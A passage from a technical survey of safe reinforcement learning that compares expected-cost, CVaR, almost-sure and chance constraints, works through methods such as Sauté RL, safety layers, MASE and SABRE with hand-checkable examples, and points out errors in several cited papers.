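Suppose a constraint allows an average of 25 violation steps per episode. One policy has 25 in every episode, while another has none in 39 of every 40 episodes and 1,000 in the fortieth. Both have an expected cost of 25 per episode (1,000/40 for the second), so both satisfy the constraint. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps, the second policy is in violation for the whole of every fortieth episode.

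An almost-sure limit of 25 on the sum would allow the first policy and reject the second. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) offers something in between, because it limits the average cost of the worst episodes. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, give a formula for it that they take from earlier work by Chow and colleagues:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(X)=\min_{\nu}\Big(\nu+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,X-\nu)\big]\Big)$$

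Here X is the total cost of an episode, 1 − α is the share of episodes counted as the worst, and ν is a cut-off. The minimum occurs when ν is the cost at which the worst episodes begin.

With α = 0.9, CVaR is the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes. For the steady policy, the best cut-off is 25. No episode exceeds it, so the CVaR is 25. For the erratic policy, the best cut-off is 0, because more than 90% of its episodes have no cost. The average excess over 0 is 25, and dividing by 0.1 gives 250. Averaging the worst 10% of episodes directly gives the same result, since a quarter of them cost 1,000 each and the rest cost nothing. The erratic policy therefore violates a CVaR limit of 25.

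A higher α makes the limit stricter. At α = 0, the CVaR is the ordinary average, which is 25 for both policies. At α = 0.975, it is the average over the worst 2.5% of episodes, which is 1,000 for the erratic policy. As α approaches 1, a CVaR limit approaches an almost-sure one.

Papers define α in opposite ways. Kushwaha and colleagues use it for the share of episodes that count as the worst, while in the formula above it is the share left out. Sootla and colleagues seem to mix the two. They set α = 0.01 in an experiment to approximate an almost-sure limit, but by their formula this would average the worst 99% of episodes, almost the same as averaging all of them. They presumably meant the worst 1%. Their printed formula also has an η where the first ν belongs.

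Average cost can hide large differences between episodes, even in an environment with no randomness. Sootla and colleagues show this with a simulated double pendulum whose task and safety costs conflict. They trained agents with Constrained Policy Optimization and with a Lagrangian version of trust region policy optimization (TRPO), an ordinary algorithm that restricts how much each update can change the policy. Whether the agents favored the task or safety depended on the starting position. The average cost met the limit, but the cost of single episodes varied widely, and some episodes resembled those of an agent trained without a constraint.

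*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for machines that act in the physical world, warns that a limit on expected cost doesn't guarantee safety on individual runs. The same caution applies to claims about safety during training. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) requires every policy the agent uses while learning to keep its expected total cost within the limit. The algorithm draws several plausible models of the system from the data so far and looks for a policy that meets a tightened limit under all of them. Under the paper's assumptions, the constraint on expected cost holds in every training episode with high probability.

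The constraint that Vignola and colleagues guarantee limits an average over random starting states and disturbances, so a policy with a disaster in one episode out of forty could satisfy it. The guarantee also requires prior knowledge, since at least one policy must be safe under every model the designer considers possible at the start, and enough sampled models for one of them to be close to the true one. They acknowledge that the number of samples their theorem prescribes can be large, but find that far fewer are enough in practice.

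### Tracking the remaining budget

An almost-sure limit on total cost is difficult for an ordinary policy to satisfy, because the policy chooses actions from the current state alone. Whether the car can tailgate for another ten seconds without exceeding the limit depends on how much it has already tailgated, which its position and speed don't show. *Sauté RL*, short for "safety augmented", solves this by adding the remaining budget to the state.

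The budget z starts at the limit d. After each step, the agent subtracts the cost and divides by the discount factor:

$$z_0=d,\qquad z_{t+1}=\frac{z_t-c(s_t,a_t)}{\gamma}$$

With a limit of 2, a discount of 0.9 and costs of 1, 0 and 1, the budget changes as follows:

| Step | Budget before | Cost | Budget after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | (2 − 1)/0.9 = 1.11 |
| 1 | 1.11 | 0 | 1.11/0.9 = 1.23 |
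| 2 | 1.23 | 1 | (1.23 − 1)/0.9 = 0.26 |

The budget grows at step 1, when the agent incurs no cost, because later costs count for less. After step 2, the discounted total is 1 + 0 + 0.81 = 1.81, which leaves 0.19 of the original 2. A cost of 1 at step 3 counts as 0.729, so the remaining 0.19 allows a cost of 0.19/0.729 ≈ 0.26 at that step. Dividing by γ at every step keeps the budget in the units of the current step.

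An agent can therefore regain budget by waiting. A budget of 0.26 is too small for another cost of 1, but after 13 steps without any cost it grows to 1.03, which is enough. A designer who counts collisions probably doesn't want later collisions to count for less. Setting γ = 1 for the cost avoids the problem, and Sootla and colleagues do this for their method in all their experiments.

Since costs are never negative, the remaining budget z stays below zero once it falls below zero. Keeping the total cost within d is therefore the same as keeping z at or above zero throughout the episode. *Sauté RL* uses this to remove the constraint. The agent gets its usual reward while z is at least zero, and a fixed penalty n at every step once z is negative. Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then train the agent, with no Lagrange multiplier to adjust.

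If n were infinite, any policy with a finite expected penalty would have to respect the limit with probability 1. In practice n must be finite, and Sootla and colleagues prove only that the best achievable value approaches the infinite-penalty value as n grows. This penalty is easier to set than the penalties Ray and colleagues objected to, because in theory it only has to be large enough. But on the double pendulum, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes over budget, while at 10,000 and 100,000 the number rose again, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems in training.

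The paper also tests the method with the penalty or the budget removed. Without the penalty, the agent behaved much like one with no constraint. When the budget was removed from its state, the agent on the double pendulum stayed far below the limit and did the task much worse, because it couldn't tell how much more cost it could incur. Removing the budget did little harm on a single pendulum, because all the test episodes began near the same position and the agent could roughly infer its budget from the time.

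In the main comparison, on the single pendulum, the researchers added the method to three ordinary algorithms and tested the trained policies on 100 episodes. With the method, every episode stayed within budget, while the Lagrangian versions and Constrained Policy Optimization each exceeded it in some. No finite test can show safety with probability 1, which is how the researchers describe this result. If a single policy has no failures in 100 episodes, its true failure rate could still be almost 3%, at 95% confidence.

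Results were more mixed in Safety Gym, where the agent receives dozens of sensor readings. A few *Sauté RL* episodes went over budget, and a few others did badly enough at the task to lower average performance. The rival algorithms did better on the task but regularly exceeded the budget. The budget was set to the average cost of an agent trained without any constraint, so algorithms that limit only average cost had little to correct. The comparison shows that limiting average cost doesn't keep each episode within budget, but it doesn't show that those algorithms fail at the problem they were designed for.

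Because the budget is the starting value of z, a designer can change it after training. Policies trained with a budget of 60 did about as well at 40 and 80 as policies trained for those budgets, although a few episodes exceeded the budget. Policies trained with a random budget between 5 and 100 in each episode stayed within budget more reliably.

*Sauté RL* doesn't prevent violations during training, since the agent learns to stay within its safety budget from episodes in which it exceeds it. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) presents an alternative for agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded data. Like *Sauté RL*, it adds the remaining budget to the state, but it calculates beforehand whether each budget is enough to finish the episode safely. The agent then excludes any action that would leave too little budget to do so.

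### Correcting each action

When limits apply at each step, the agent can check an action before taking it. In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) add a safety layer to the policy. The layer changes the policy's proposed action as little as needed to keep a measured quantity, such as a temperature or a distance from a wall, within a fixed limit at the next step. The aim is to respect this limit at every step throughout training.

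The layer needs to know how an action will affect the measured quantity. Before reinforcement learning begins, a small neural network learns this from recorded steps. If the quantity is now q(s), the model predicts that after action a it will be

$$q(s')\approx q(s)+g(s)^{\top}a$$

where g(s), the network's output, gives the effect of each component of the action. The effect can vary between states in complicated ways, but within one state it is proportional to the action. This simplification turns the correction into a short calculation. If μ is the proposed action and C is the limit, the layer computes

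$$\lambda=\max\Big(0,\;\frac{q(s)+g(s)^{\top}\mu-C}{g(s)^{\top}g(s)}\Big),\qquad a=\mu-\lambda\,g(s)$$

Suppose a data centre is at 26°C with a limit of 27°C, and an action is a pair of numbers for how far to turn down the fans and the pumps. Let g = (2, 1), so the fans have twice the effect of the pumps. The policy proposes (1, 0.5), which would raise the temperature to 26 + 2 + 0.5 = 28.5°C. Dividing the 1.5 degree excess by the dot product of g with itself, which is 5, gives λ = 0.3. Subtracting λg from the proposed action gives (1 − 0.6, 0.5 − 0.3) = (0.4, 0.2), which brings the predicted temperature to 27°C. If the proposed action had been safe, λ would have been zero and the action would not have changed.

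The formula is valid only if at most one constraint needs correcting at a time and some safe action exists. It also accounts for only the next step. A car already going too fast to stop before a wall, for example, has no safe action. Dalal and colleagues therefore restrict their claims to physical systems in which a small adjustment takes effect quickly, and they leave a margin for inertia.

They tested the layer on four simulated tasks: steering a ball in one and in three dimensions, and flying a spaceship through a corridor and around a diamond-shaped arena. Across ten runs of each task, the agent with the layer never left the permitted region. The researchers also tried penalising the agent for approaching a boundary, starting the penalty at six different distances. At every distance, a substantial share of episodes ended in a violation. On the spaceship tasks, only the agent with the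 safety layer learned to reach the target, partly because violations usually ended the other agents' episodes before they could find it.

The record of zero violations covers only the period after the layer learned its model. The researchers first collected data from 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, and those episodes could end in a violation. The paper suggests that in a real system the data might come from existing logs, but someone or something must already have explored near the limits to produce them. When the data came from episodes that each repeated one random action, the model's predictions improved but the layer kept the agent less safe.

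The method also relies on a measurement that changes gradually. An indicator cost would be 0 at both 20°C and 26.9°C, so the model couldn't learn which actions bring the room closer to the limit.

### Limits that change during the episode

In *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023) study the most flexible of the five forms, the almost-sure limit that can change from step to step. They call this the generalised safe exploration problem. The constraint must hold during and after training, and the agent learns each limit only when it reaches that step.

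The problem can be impossible to solve without further assumptions. If the limit is 0.1 and every available action costs 0.5, the agent can't comply. The 2023 paper therefore gives the agent an emergency stop, which it can use in any state to return to the start. The paper's method, MASE, also requires an estimate of each action's cost, with a margin of error that holds for all states and actions with probability at least 1 − δ.

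At each step, MASE keeps only the actions whose estimated cost plus margin is within the current limit. If the limit is 0.5, it keeps an action with an estimated cost of 0.3 ± 0.1, because the cost is at most 0.4, but rejects one at 0.3 ± 0.3, because the cost could be 0.6. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then chooses among the remaining actions. If no action passes, the agent uses the emergency stop, and MASE penalizes the action that led to that state.

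MASE penalizes a stop in inverse proportion to the smallest margin of error in the state where the agent stopped, so reducing the margin from 0.5 to 0.05 makes the penalty ten times larger. The penalty is small when the margin is wide because a safe action may have existed and the stop may have been unnecessary. A narrow margin means the agent was in danger, so the penalty is large. MASE recalculates the penalties for earlier episodes as its estimates improve.

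The method guarantees safety with probability at least 1 − δ, although the constraint requires probability 1. This guarantee also depends on the margins being correct and the emergency stop working. Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that a stop may require expensive human help, especially if the agent is in a remote or hazardous place, and suggest that a future agent should learn to return by itself.

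The 2023 paper tested MASE on two Safety Gym tasks with an indicator cost and a limit of 20 on the total, using five runs per method. MASE stayed within the limit in every episode, including during training. Sauté RL exceeded it in some episodes, and Constrained Policy Optimization and the Lagrangian method did so repeatedly, even after training. All the other methods eventually earned more reward than MASE. The paper suggests that this is because MASE's cautious margins triggered frequent stops, which kept the agent from exploring. The guarantee applies less directly to this experiment because the relevant theorem in effect assumes that cost varies smoothly with state and action, while an indicator cost jumps between 0 and 1.

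To apply MASE to a total, the researchers set the limit at each step to the remaining budget. This doesn't make any one step safer, because an indicator cost is never more than 1, so every action passes as long as the remaining budget is at least 1. Without discounting, the agent can use up all 20 violation steps, even consecutively, before MASE rejects anything. The budget formula in the paper's experimental section mistakenly divides by γ only once, while the appendix correctly divides by γ once for every step so far. In the earlier example, the incorrect formula would give a budget of 0.21 at step 3 instead of 0.26.

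### Whether limits at each step can replace a limit on the total

The main theoretical claims in the 2024 survey also rely on using the remaining budget as the limit at each step. Wachi and colleagues say that one problem can be transformed into another if every constraint of the first kind has a counterpart of the second kind that exactly the same policies satisfy. They claim that a constraint on the expected sum of costs can be transformed into constraints on the expected cost at each step, and an almost-sure constraint on the sum into almost-sure limits that change from step to step. They conclude that the two step-wise forms are more general.

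Their proof starts from the budget z. A total stays within d exactly when no single cost exceeds the budget remaining at that step:

$$\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}c(s_t,a_t)\le d\iff c(s_t,a_t)\le z_t\quad\text{for every }t$$

The limit at step t is set to z_t for the almost-sure sum and to the average of z_t under the policy for the expected sum. But the survey defines the limits of a step-wise problem as a list of numbers, one for each step. Neither z_t nor its average is a fixed number, because the budget z_t depends on what the agent has already done and its average depends on the policy.

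The survey contains no worked example showing whether this matters. The following example is not from the literature, but it can be verified by hand. An agent passes through two states in sequence, and in each it can choose an action that costs 1 or one that costs 0. The limit on the total cost is 1, and the discount factor is 0.9.

| Cost in the first state | Cost in the second state | Discounted total | Within the limit of 1? |
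|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1.9 | No |

Fixed limits for each state cannot replace the limit on the total, because no pair of them allows the first three rows and excludes the fourth. The second row is allowed, so the first state's limit must be at least 1. The third row is allowed, so the second state's limit must also be at least 1. Any such pair also allows the fourth row, although its total is 1.9.

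Changing the cost function doesn't help, because if the cost depends only on the current state and action and has a fixed limit, the agent's earlier actions don't affect which actions are permitted in either state. If the costly action is permitted in each state separately, the agent may take it in both.

The same result holds for the expected sum under random policies. Let p be the probability that the agent takes the costly action in the first state, and q the probability that it does so in the second. The limit on the expected sum is p + 0.9q ≤ 1, so the allowed values of p and q, plotted on a graph, form a square with one corner cut off. Fixed limits on the expected cost at each step cap p and q separately, so the values they allow always form a rectangle.

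The problem disappears if the limits can depend on the history or the policy. In the almost-sure case, the agent starts with a budget of 1. If it takes the costly action in the first state, its budget falls to 0 and it can't take that action again. If it doesn't, its budget rises to 1.11 and it can still take the costly action. In the expected case, the second limit becomes (1 − p)/0.9, and requiring q to be at most this is the same as requiring p + 0.9q ≤ 1. The survey's proofs therefore work if step-wise limits can depend on the history or the policy, but not if they are fixed lists, as the survey defines them. Its simpler claim, that a fixed almost-sure limit is a special case of a changing one, holds either way.

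The 2023 paper by Wachi and colleagues has a stronger case for the almost-sure sum. In its setup, the agent knows each step's limit only when that step arrives, so the limit could depend on earlier costs. The paper explicitly excludes expected sums and CVaR limits from its general problem. The claim about expected sums came a year later, in the survey.

The version of the survey in the proceedings of the 2024 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence has the same definitions and proofs. In both versions, Wachi and colleagues also end the sum in their first lemma one step too early, which leaves out the cost of the final step. The proof uses the full sum, so this is only a slip. One search found no later correction of either point.

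An agent can calculate a limit that depends on its history by subtracting costs as they occur, as *Sauté RL* and MASE do. Calculating a limit that depends on the policy's average costs requires working out those averages first, and anyone who has them could simply add them up and check the total. A step-wise algorithm used for a limit on a total therefore needs to accept limits that depend on earlier costs.

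Fixed limits can still be a cautious substitute. In the two-state example, a limit of 0.5 in each state guarantees an expected total of at most 0.95, but it also excludes policies that the original constraint allows, such as always taking the costly action in the first state and never in the second.

Some recent methods recalculate the step limit during the episode. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a limit for each action from the remaining budget, the number of steps left and the current conditions. If the car in the first example used 20 of its 45 seconds in town, dividing the rest equally would allow it 5 seconds in each motorway minute. This is stricter than MASE's conversion, which would let the car use all 25 remaining seconds at once.

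The designer then decides how to divide the budget, and the guarantee depends on that choice. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) says that its safety argument holds only if each step limit is a valid share of the remaining budget, a safe action exists, and the agent recognises and predicts changes in its surroundings well enough. If the agent underestimates how dangerous the motorway will be, it may use too much of its budget in town.

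## What a zero-or-one violation signal can express

A limit on the total of a numerical cost, such as seconds of tailgating, restricts an amount. The total of an indicator cost is the number of violating steps, and its average at any one step is the probability of a violation at that step. A designer who confuses counts with probabilities can set a limit 50 times stricter than intended, or one that lets the agent crash in every episode.

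### Probabilities and counts

Let U be the unsafe set, the states that the designer has declared the agent must not enter. The indicator cost at step t is 1 if the state s_t is in U, and its expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\mathbf{1}\{s_t\in U\}\big]=1\cdot\mathbb{P}_\pi(s_t\in U)+0\cdot\mathbb{P}_\pi(s_t\notin U)=\mathbb{P}_\pi(s_t\in U)$$

If a robot is in a forbidden area at step 7 in 3% of episodes, its expected cost at step 7 is 0.03. Adding the violation probabilities for all steps in the episode gives the expected number of steps in U. This holds even when violations at different steps depend on each other, for example because a robot stuck in U at step 7 is probably still stuck there at step 8.

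Wachi and colleagues list two constraints that start from an unsafe set. The state constraint limits expected visits, usually with a discount factor γ:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}\{s_t\in U\}\Big]\le d$$

The joint chance constraint limits the probability of any visit during the episode:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\big(s_t\in U\text{ for some }t\big)\le\delta$$

### How a limit on visits differs from a limit on entry

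Let V be the number of steps that the agent spends in U during one episode. Without discounting, the expected value of V is never smaller than the probability of a visit. To see why, compare V with a number that is 1 if the agent visits U at all and 0 if it doesn't. In an episode without a visit both are 0, and in any other episode V is at least 1. Averaging over episodes gives the union bound, also known as Boole's inequality:

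$$\mathbb{P}_\pi(V\ge1)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[V]=\sum_t\mathbb{P}_\pi(s_t\in U)$$

A designer who wants at most a 1% chance of entering U can therefore limit the expected count to 0.01. Wachi and colleagues call this a conservative approximation, because every policy it allows also satisfies the chance constraint. They take the argument from Ono and colleagues, who used it in 2015 for robotic space exploration. Because chance constraints are hard to solve directly, most methods for them need an approximation of this kind or a strong assumption such as known linear dynamics.

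The approximation can exclude many acceptable policies. How many depends on how long visits last, since

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[V]=\mathbb{P}_\pi(V\ge1)\times\mathbb{E}_\pi[V\mid V\ge1]$$

Suppose 1% of episodes enter the unsafe set and stay there for 50 steps. The probability of entering is 0.01, but the expected number of unsafe steps per episode is 0.01 × 50 = 0.5. If visits still last 50 steps, limiting that expected number to 0.01 means at most 0.01/50 = 0.02% of episodes, or one in 5,000, can enter the set.

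Raising the count limit to 0.5 would let this policy through, but it would also admit a policy that enters the unsafe set in half of all episodes and leaves after one step:

| Episodes that enter U | Steps per visit | Expected count | Count at most 0.5? | Count at most 0.01? | Entry in at most 1%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50 | 0.5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 0.5 | Yes | No | No |
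| 1 in 5,000 | 50 | 0.01 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 0.01 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Which limit is better depends on the harm. Radiation damage builds up over time, so a robot near a reactor should have a limit on the number of unsafe steps. That limit also gives the robot a reason to leave quickly, whereas a limit on entry gives it no reason to leave once it is inside. A robot that falls down a staircase does its damage once, so a limit on entry suits this case better. A count of 50 unsafe steps would only show how long the simulator kept running after the fall.

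The survey's theorem about this approximation is mistakenly stated for the constraint on expected cost at each step, but its proof is about expected visits. The theorem as written also holds for an indicator cost if the per-step limits sum to at most δ.

### Ending the episode at the first violation

If the episode ends as soon as the agent enters U, V can only be 0 or 1. Its undiscounted average then equals the probability of entering U, so the two constraints are equivalent. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2005) uses this equivalence to treat the probability of reaching an error state as an ordinary sum of costs.

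The probability can then be calculated backwards. *Assured RL* (2020), which also ends the episode at the first damage, calculates it as the expected damage at the next step plus the average probability of damage from the state that follows. Suppose a robot must pass three doorways, with a 2% chance of a collision at each. Its risk is 0.02 before the last doorway, 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0396 before the last two, and 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0396 = 0.0588 before all three. If the robot carried on after a collision, the expected number of collisions would be 0.06. This is the union bound, and it is close to the true probability here because violations are rare and don't cluster.

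Ending the episode at a violation, however, means that the agent never practises recovering, and it also changes the agent's reward. An agent that loses a point per step for being slow, for example, loses fewer points if it crashes early. A designer can avoid both problems by letting the episode continue and adding to the state one bit that records whether a violation has occurred. If the signal is one only at the first violation, its expected total is again the probability of a visit. But the agent again has no safety reason to leave once it is inside the unsafe region.

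### What discounting does to a violation

Discounted costs no longer correspond to probabilities. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 100 counts as 0.99^100 ≈ 0.37, and one at step 500 counts as 0.0066.

An agent can lower its discounted violation count by delaying a violation as well as by preventing it. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, the episode ends at the first violation, and the limit on the discounted count is 0.01. If violations happen only at step 100, the limit allows them in up to 2.7% of episodes, since 0.027 × 0.37 ≈ 0.01. If they happen only at step 500, a policy that violates the constraint in every episode has a discounted count of 0.0066 and satisfies the limit.

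The union bound requires a discount factor of γ = 1. Wachi and colleagues include this condition in their theorem, although their definition of the state constraint allows only factors below 1. Geibel and Wysotzki also treat discounted risk as an underestimate of the true probability.

Discounting is appropriate if the task could stop at random. A discount factor of 0.99 is equivalent to a 1% chance at every step that the task ends for reasons unrelated to the agent, so the task lasts 100 steps on average. The discounted count is then the expected number of violations before the task ends. If a robot always works a shift of 1,000 steps, discounting gives too little weight to violations near the end of the shift.

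### Error states before modern benchmarks

Dividing states into safe and unsafe ones is older than the neural-network methods that now do it. Defining safety by human-labelled states goes back to Hans and colleagues (2008), who tested their method on a simplified simulation of a gas turbine. In addition to a yes-or-no label, they used a function that estimates how safe a state is and a backup policy that leads the system from critical states back to safe ones.

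In *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk* (2001), Geibel defined risk as the probability of entering a fatal state, when most work measured it by the variance of the return. He discounted the reward but not the risk, so a late failure counted as much as an early one.

Geibel and Wysotzki developed this into a method for maximising a policy's value V while keeping its risk ρ below a threshold. The agent maximises the weighted objective

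$$\xi V-\rho$$

where ξ ≥ 0 sets the importance of reward. Dividing by ξ gives V − ρ/ξ, so 1/ξ does the work of the Lagrange multiplier. The algorithm starts at ξ = 0, where only risk counts, to find out whether any policy can meet the threshold. It then raises ξ in steps until the risk becomes too high.

For the delivery robot from the first section, the fast route scores 10ξ − 0.2 and the slow route scores 6ξ. The scores are equal at ξ = 0.05, the inverse of the multiplier of 20 found earlier. The robot takes the slow route when ξ is below 0.05 and the fast route when ξ is above it, but the fast route's risk of 0.2 exceeds the limit of 0.1. Because the algorithm looks for policies without randomness, it settles on the slow route and earns 6, while choosing a route by coin toss earns 8.

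The main experiment involved a feed tank upstream of a distillation column, with random inflows. Earlier researchers had formulated the task as a control problem with chance constraints and solved it under restrictive assumptions about the model. Geibel and Wysotzki's method needs no model, and it worked after they relaxed some of these assumptions. However, the method is a heuristic, and it needs to visit error states, which is acceptable in a simulation but may not be in a chemical plant.

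### Severity, distance and warning

An indicator cost does not record how bad a violation is, how close the agent came to one, or whether one is about to happen. Suppose a car is heading for a wall at 30 metres per second and can brake at 7 metres per second squared. Ten times a second, it receives a cost of 1 if it has collided and 0 otherwise. The car needs about 64 metres to stop, so at 50 metres from the wall a collision is already unavoidable, but even under full braking the cost stays at 0 for another 2.3 seconds, or 22 steps. The cost was also 0 for the last action that could have prevented the crash.

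A zero-or-one violation signal is 1 at the moment of collision whether a car brakes and hits a wall at 14 metres per second or keeps going and hits it at 30, with about 4.6 times the kinetic energy. An agent that learns about safety only from this signal has no safety reason to brake once a collision is certain.

Designers can recover some of this with indicators by giving light contact and serious injury separate ones, each with its own limit. They can also extend the unsafe set to include a margin around the wall, so that the cost becomes 1 before contact. This gives an earlier warning but prevents the agent from using the margin, and the signal is still constant on either side of the new boundary.

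The expected future cost varies with distance, even though the cost itself doesn't. As the car approaches too fast, its probability of an eventual collision rises from near 0 to 1, and a safety critic is trained to estimate this probability. If the critic learns from the indicator alone, it needs examples of violations, which a nearly safe policy rarely produces.

### How many clean episodes are enough

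An absence of violations is weak evidence of safety. If a policy has a probability p of a violation in each episode, the chance that N independent episodes are all clean is (1 − p)^N. The upper bound on p at 95% confidence is the value for which this chance is 5%:

$$(1-p)^N=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/N}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{N}\approx\frac{3}{N}$$

For the 100 clean episodes in the Sauté RL test, this gives the bound of almost 3% mentioned earlier. Supporting a claim that the violation rate is at most one in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean episodes. If one of the N episodes has a violation, the bound rises to about 4.7/N, and the same claim needs about 47,000 episodes.

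Estimating a failure probability takes even more data than bounding it. Measuring a probability of one in 1,000 with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 100 failures, or about 100,000 episodes.

The rule assumes that the policy and the environment stay the same and that the episodes are independent. Researchers can't pool violation-free episodes from training, because each update changes the policy. They also can't count each step as a separate trial, because a robot that is safe at one step is usually safe at the next for the same reason.

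Measuring distance can support a much stronger claim from the same number of runs, but only with an extra assumption. Suppose that in 100 runs a robot's closest approach to a person averages 50 centimetres, with a standard deviation of 10. If these distances follow a normal distribution, contact is five standard deviations from the average and should happen about once in 3.5 million runs. The indicator shows only that the rate is probably below 3%. But 100 runs can't confirm that the distances follow a normal distribution so far from the average, and a failed sensor could cause a collision that the distribution doesn't account for.

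### Learning from safe and unsafe labels

Binary feedback also makes it harder to find the boundary of the safe region. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) describes a cleaning robot whose owner can say whether an action is safe more easily than score it.

Suppose safety depends only on a robot's distance from a staircase. If the owner labels 80 centimetres safe and 20 centimetres unsafe, the boundary could be anywhere between them. Now suppose the owner instead gives scores that change linearly with distance, with 0 at the boundary. A score of 5 at 80 centimetres and 3 at 60 puts the boundary at 30 centimetres, so the robot can locate it from two safe positions. Bennett and colleagues make a similar comparison and find that even noisy scores leave a much smaller region where safety is uncertain than perfect labels do. This advantage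 depends on knowing the shape of the safety function.

The SABRE algorithm keeps every candidate safety rule that is consistent with the labels so far. It uses only policies whose actions all the remaining candidates classify as safe. Between episodes, it requests labels from a person for actions on which the candidates disagree, in states the agent has already seen. To find more such actions, it trains the agent with a temporary reward for reaching states where the candidates disagree. Once little disagreement remains in the states the agent can reach, it trains the agent on the real task under the same safety restriction.

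SABRE never takes an unsafe action during training, provided that the true safety rule is among the candidates and the designer knows one safe policy to start with, such as standing still. Bennett and colleagues describe the first assumption as a major limitation. Under further technical conditions, the final policy is also close to the best safe one with high probability. The number of labels needed grows slowly as the permitted shortfall in reward shrinks. Reducing the shortfall from 0.1 to 0.01 requires at least ten times as many episodes but only about twice as many labels.

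In a proof-of-concept experiment with 21 hidden states, four actions and five steps per episode, SABRE reached a nearly optimal return within 7,000 episodes without taking any unsafe actions. It requested labels for about 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered. An ordinary algorithm without safety rules reached a similar return but took many unsafe actions. The task is small and fits SABRE's assumptions, so the result is only weak evidence of how the method would perform if the true rule were missing from the candidates.

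SABRE avoids violations because a person can judge an action before the agent tries it, whereas a collision sensor reports a violation only afterwards. In *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) study the second case, where the agent receives a damage signal of 0 or 1 after each action. They accept that an agent without a model can't avoid damage while it learns, and try to limit how often it uses unsafe actions.

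In the paper's simplest case, the agent chooses repeatedly among several machines, and any machine that can cause damage is unsafe. The agent discards a machine the first time it causes damage. This rule never discards a safe machine, but detecting one that causes damage with probability μ takes 1/μ uses on average. Suppose two of ten machines each fail once in 100 uses on average. The agent then has two accidents and uses the unsafe machines 200 times on average before discarding both. If it chooses evenly among the remaining machines, the paper's bound on the average number of uses of all machines before it finds both is about 1,080.

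Castellano and colleagues argue that finding safe actions is easier than finding the best one, because a single accident rules a machine out. The total exposure to unsafe machines stays finite, while the reward lost in searching for the best machine keeps growing. But the agent can't tell when it has ruled out every unsafe machine unless it knows the lowest failure probability an unsafe machine might have, because after N tries without an accident, a machine could still have a failure probability of about 3/N.

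If the designer tolerates damage in some uses, say 1%, a single accident does not show that a machine is unsafe. The agent then needs a statistical test that accumulates evidence over many uses, and it will sometimes discard an acceptable machine. To make this error less often, the agent must use unsafe machines for longer before discarding them.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021), the agent may suffer at most Δ units of damage per episode, with probability 1. As in Sauté RL, it tracks its remaining budget. With a binary signal the budget is a whole number, and the paper calculates the smallest budget k* that makes each action safe:

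$$k_*(s,a)=\max_{s'\text{ possible}}\Big[\mathbf{1}\{\text{damage possible}\}+\min_{a'}k_*(s',a')\Big]$$

Suppose a robot has a one in 1,000 chance of damaging a wheel at each of two kerbs, and can take a detour around the second. Crossing the second kerb requires a budget of 1, and the detour requires 0. Crossing the first also requires 1, because in the worst case the robot damages a wheel there and then takes the detour. With a budget of 1, the robot can cross the first kerb, and can also cross the second if the first did no damage. A policy that ignores past damage would have to take the detour every time.

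The formula depends on which outcomes are possible and ignores how likely they are. Without the detour, a budget of 1 would rule out the route, although the chance of damage at both kerbs is one in a million. This makes the requirement stricter than most chance constraints. But if the designer permits no damage, an expected count of 0, a violation probability of 0 and an almost-sure limit of 0 all allow the same policies, because a count that is never negative can average 0 only if it is 0 with probability 1. Discounting does not change this, because every violation keeps some weight.

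### Safety as a probability of staying in a set

Two papers from 2026 define safety as a high probability of staying in a safe set, in place of a limit on average cost. Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, look for a set of states from which the agent can remain inside that same set for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. The calculation starts from an indicator that is 1 inside a set Ω and 0 outside, and works backwards:

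$$p_N(x)=\mathbf{1}_\Omega(x),\qquad p_j(x)=\mathbf{1}_\Omega(x)\,\max_u\,\mathbb{E}\big[p_{j+1}(x')\mid x,u\big]$$

Suppose a robot is on a ledge with three positions, and position 1 is next to the edge. At each step it tries to move away from the edge, or to stay put if it is already at position 3. It succeeds with probability 0.9 and slips one position towards the edge with probability 0.1. Its probability of staying on the ledge is:

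| Position | No steps left | One step left | Two steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The indicator is the same at all three positions, but after two backward steps the probabilities rank them by danger. A designer who knows how the robot moves can therefore get a warning from a zero-or-one signal without the robot having to fall.

A small change in ε can leave no acceptable set. With N = 2 and ε = 0.1, all three positions form an acceptable set. With ε = 0.05, position 1 fails, so the robot must stay within positions 2 and 3. A slip from position 2 now counts as leaving the set, so position 2 fails too. Position 3 alone doesn't work either, because the robot stays there for two steps with a probability of only 0.81.

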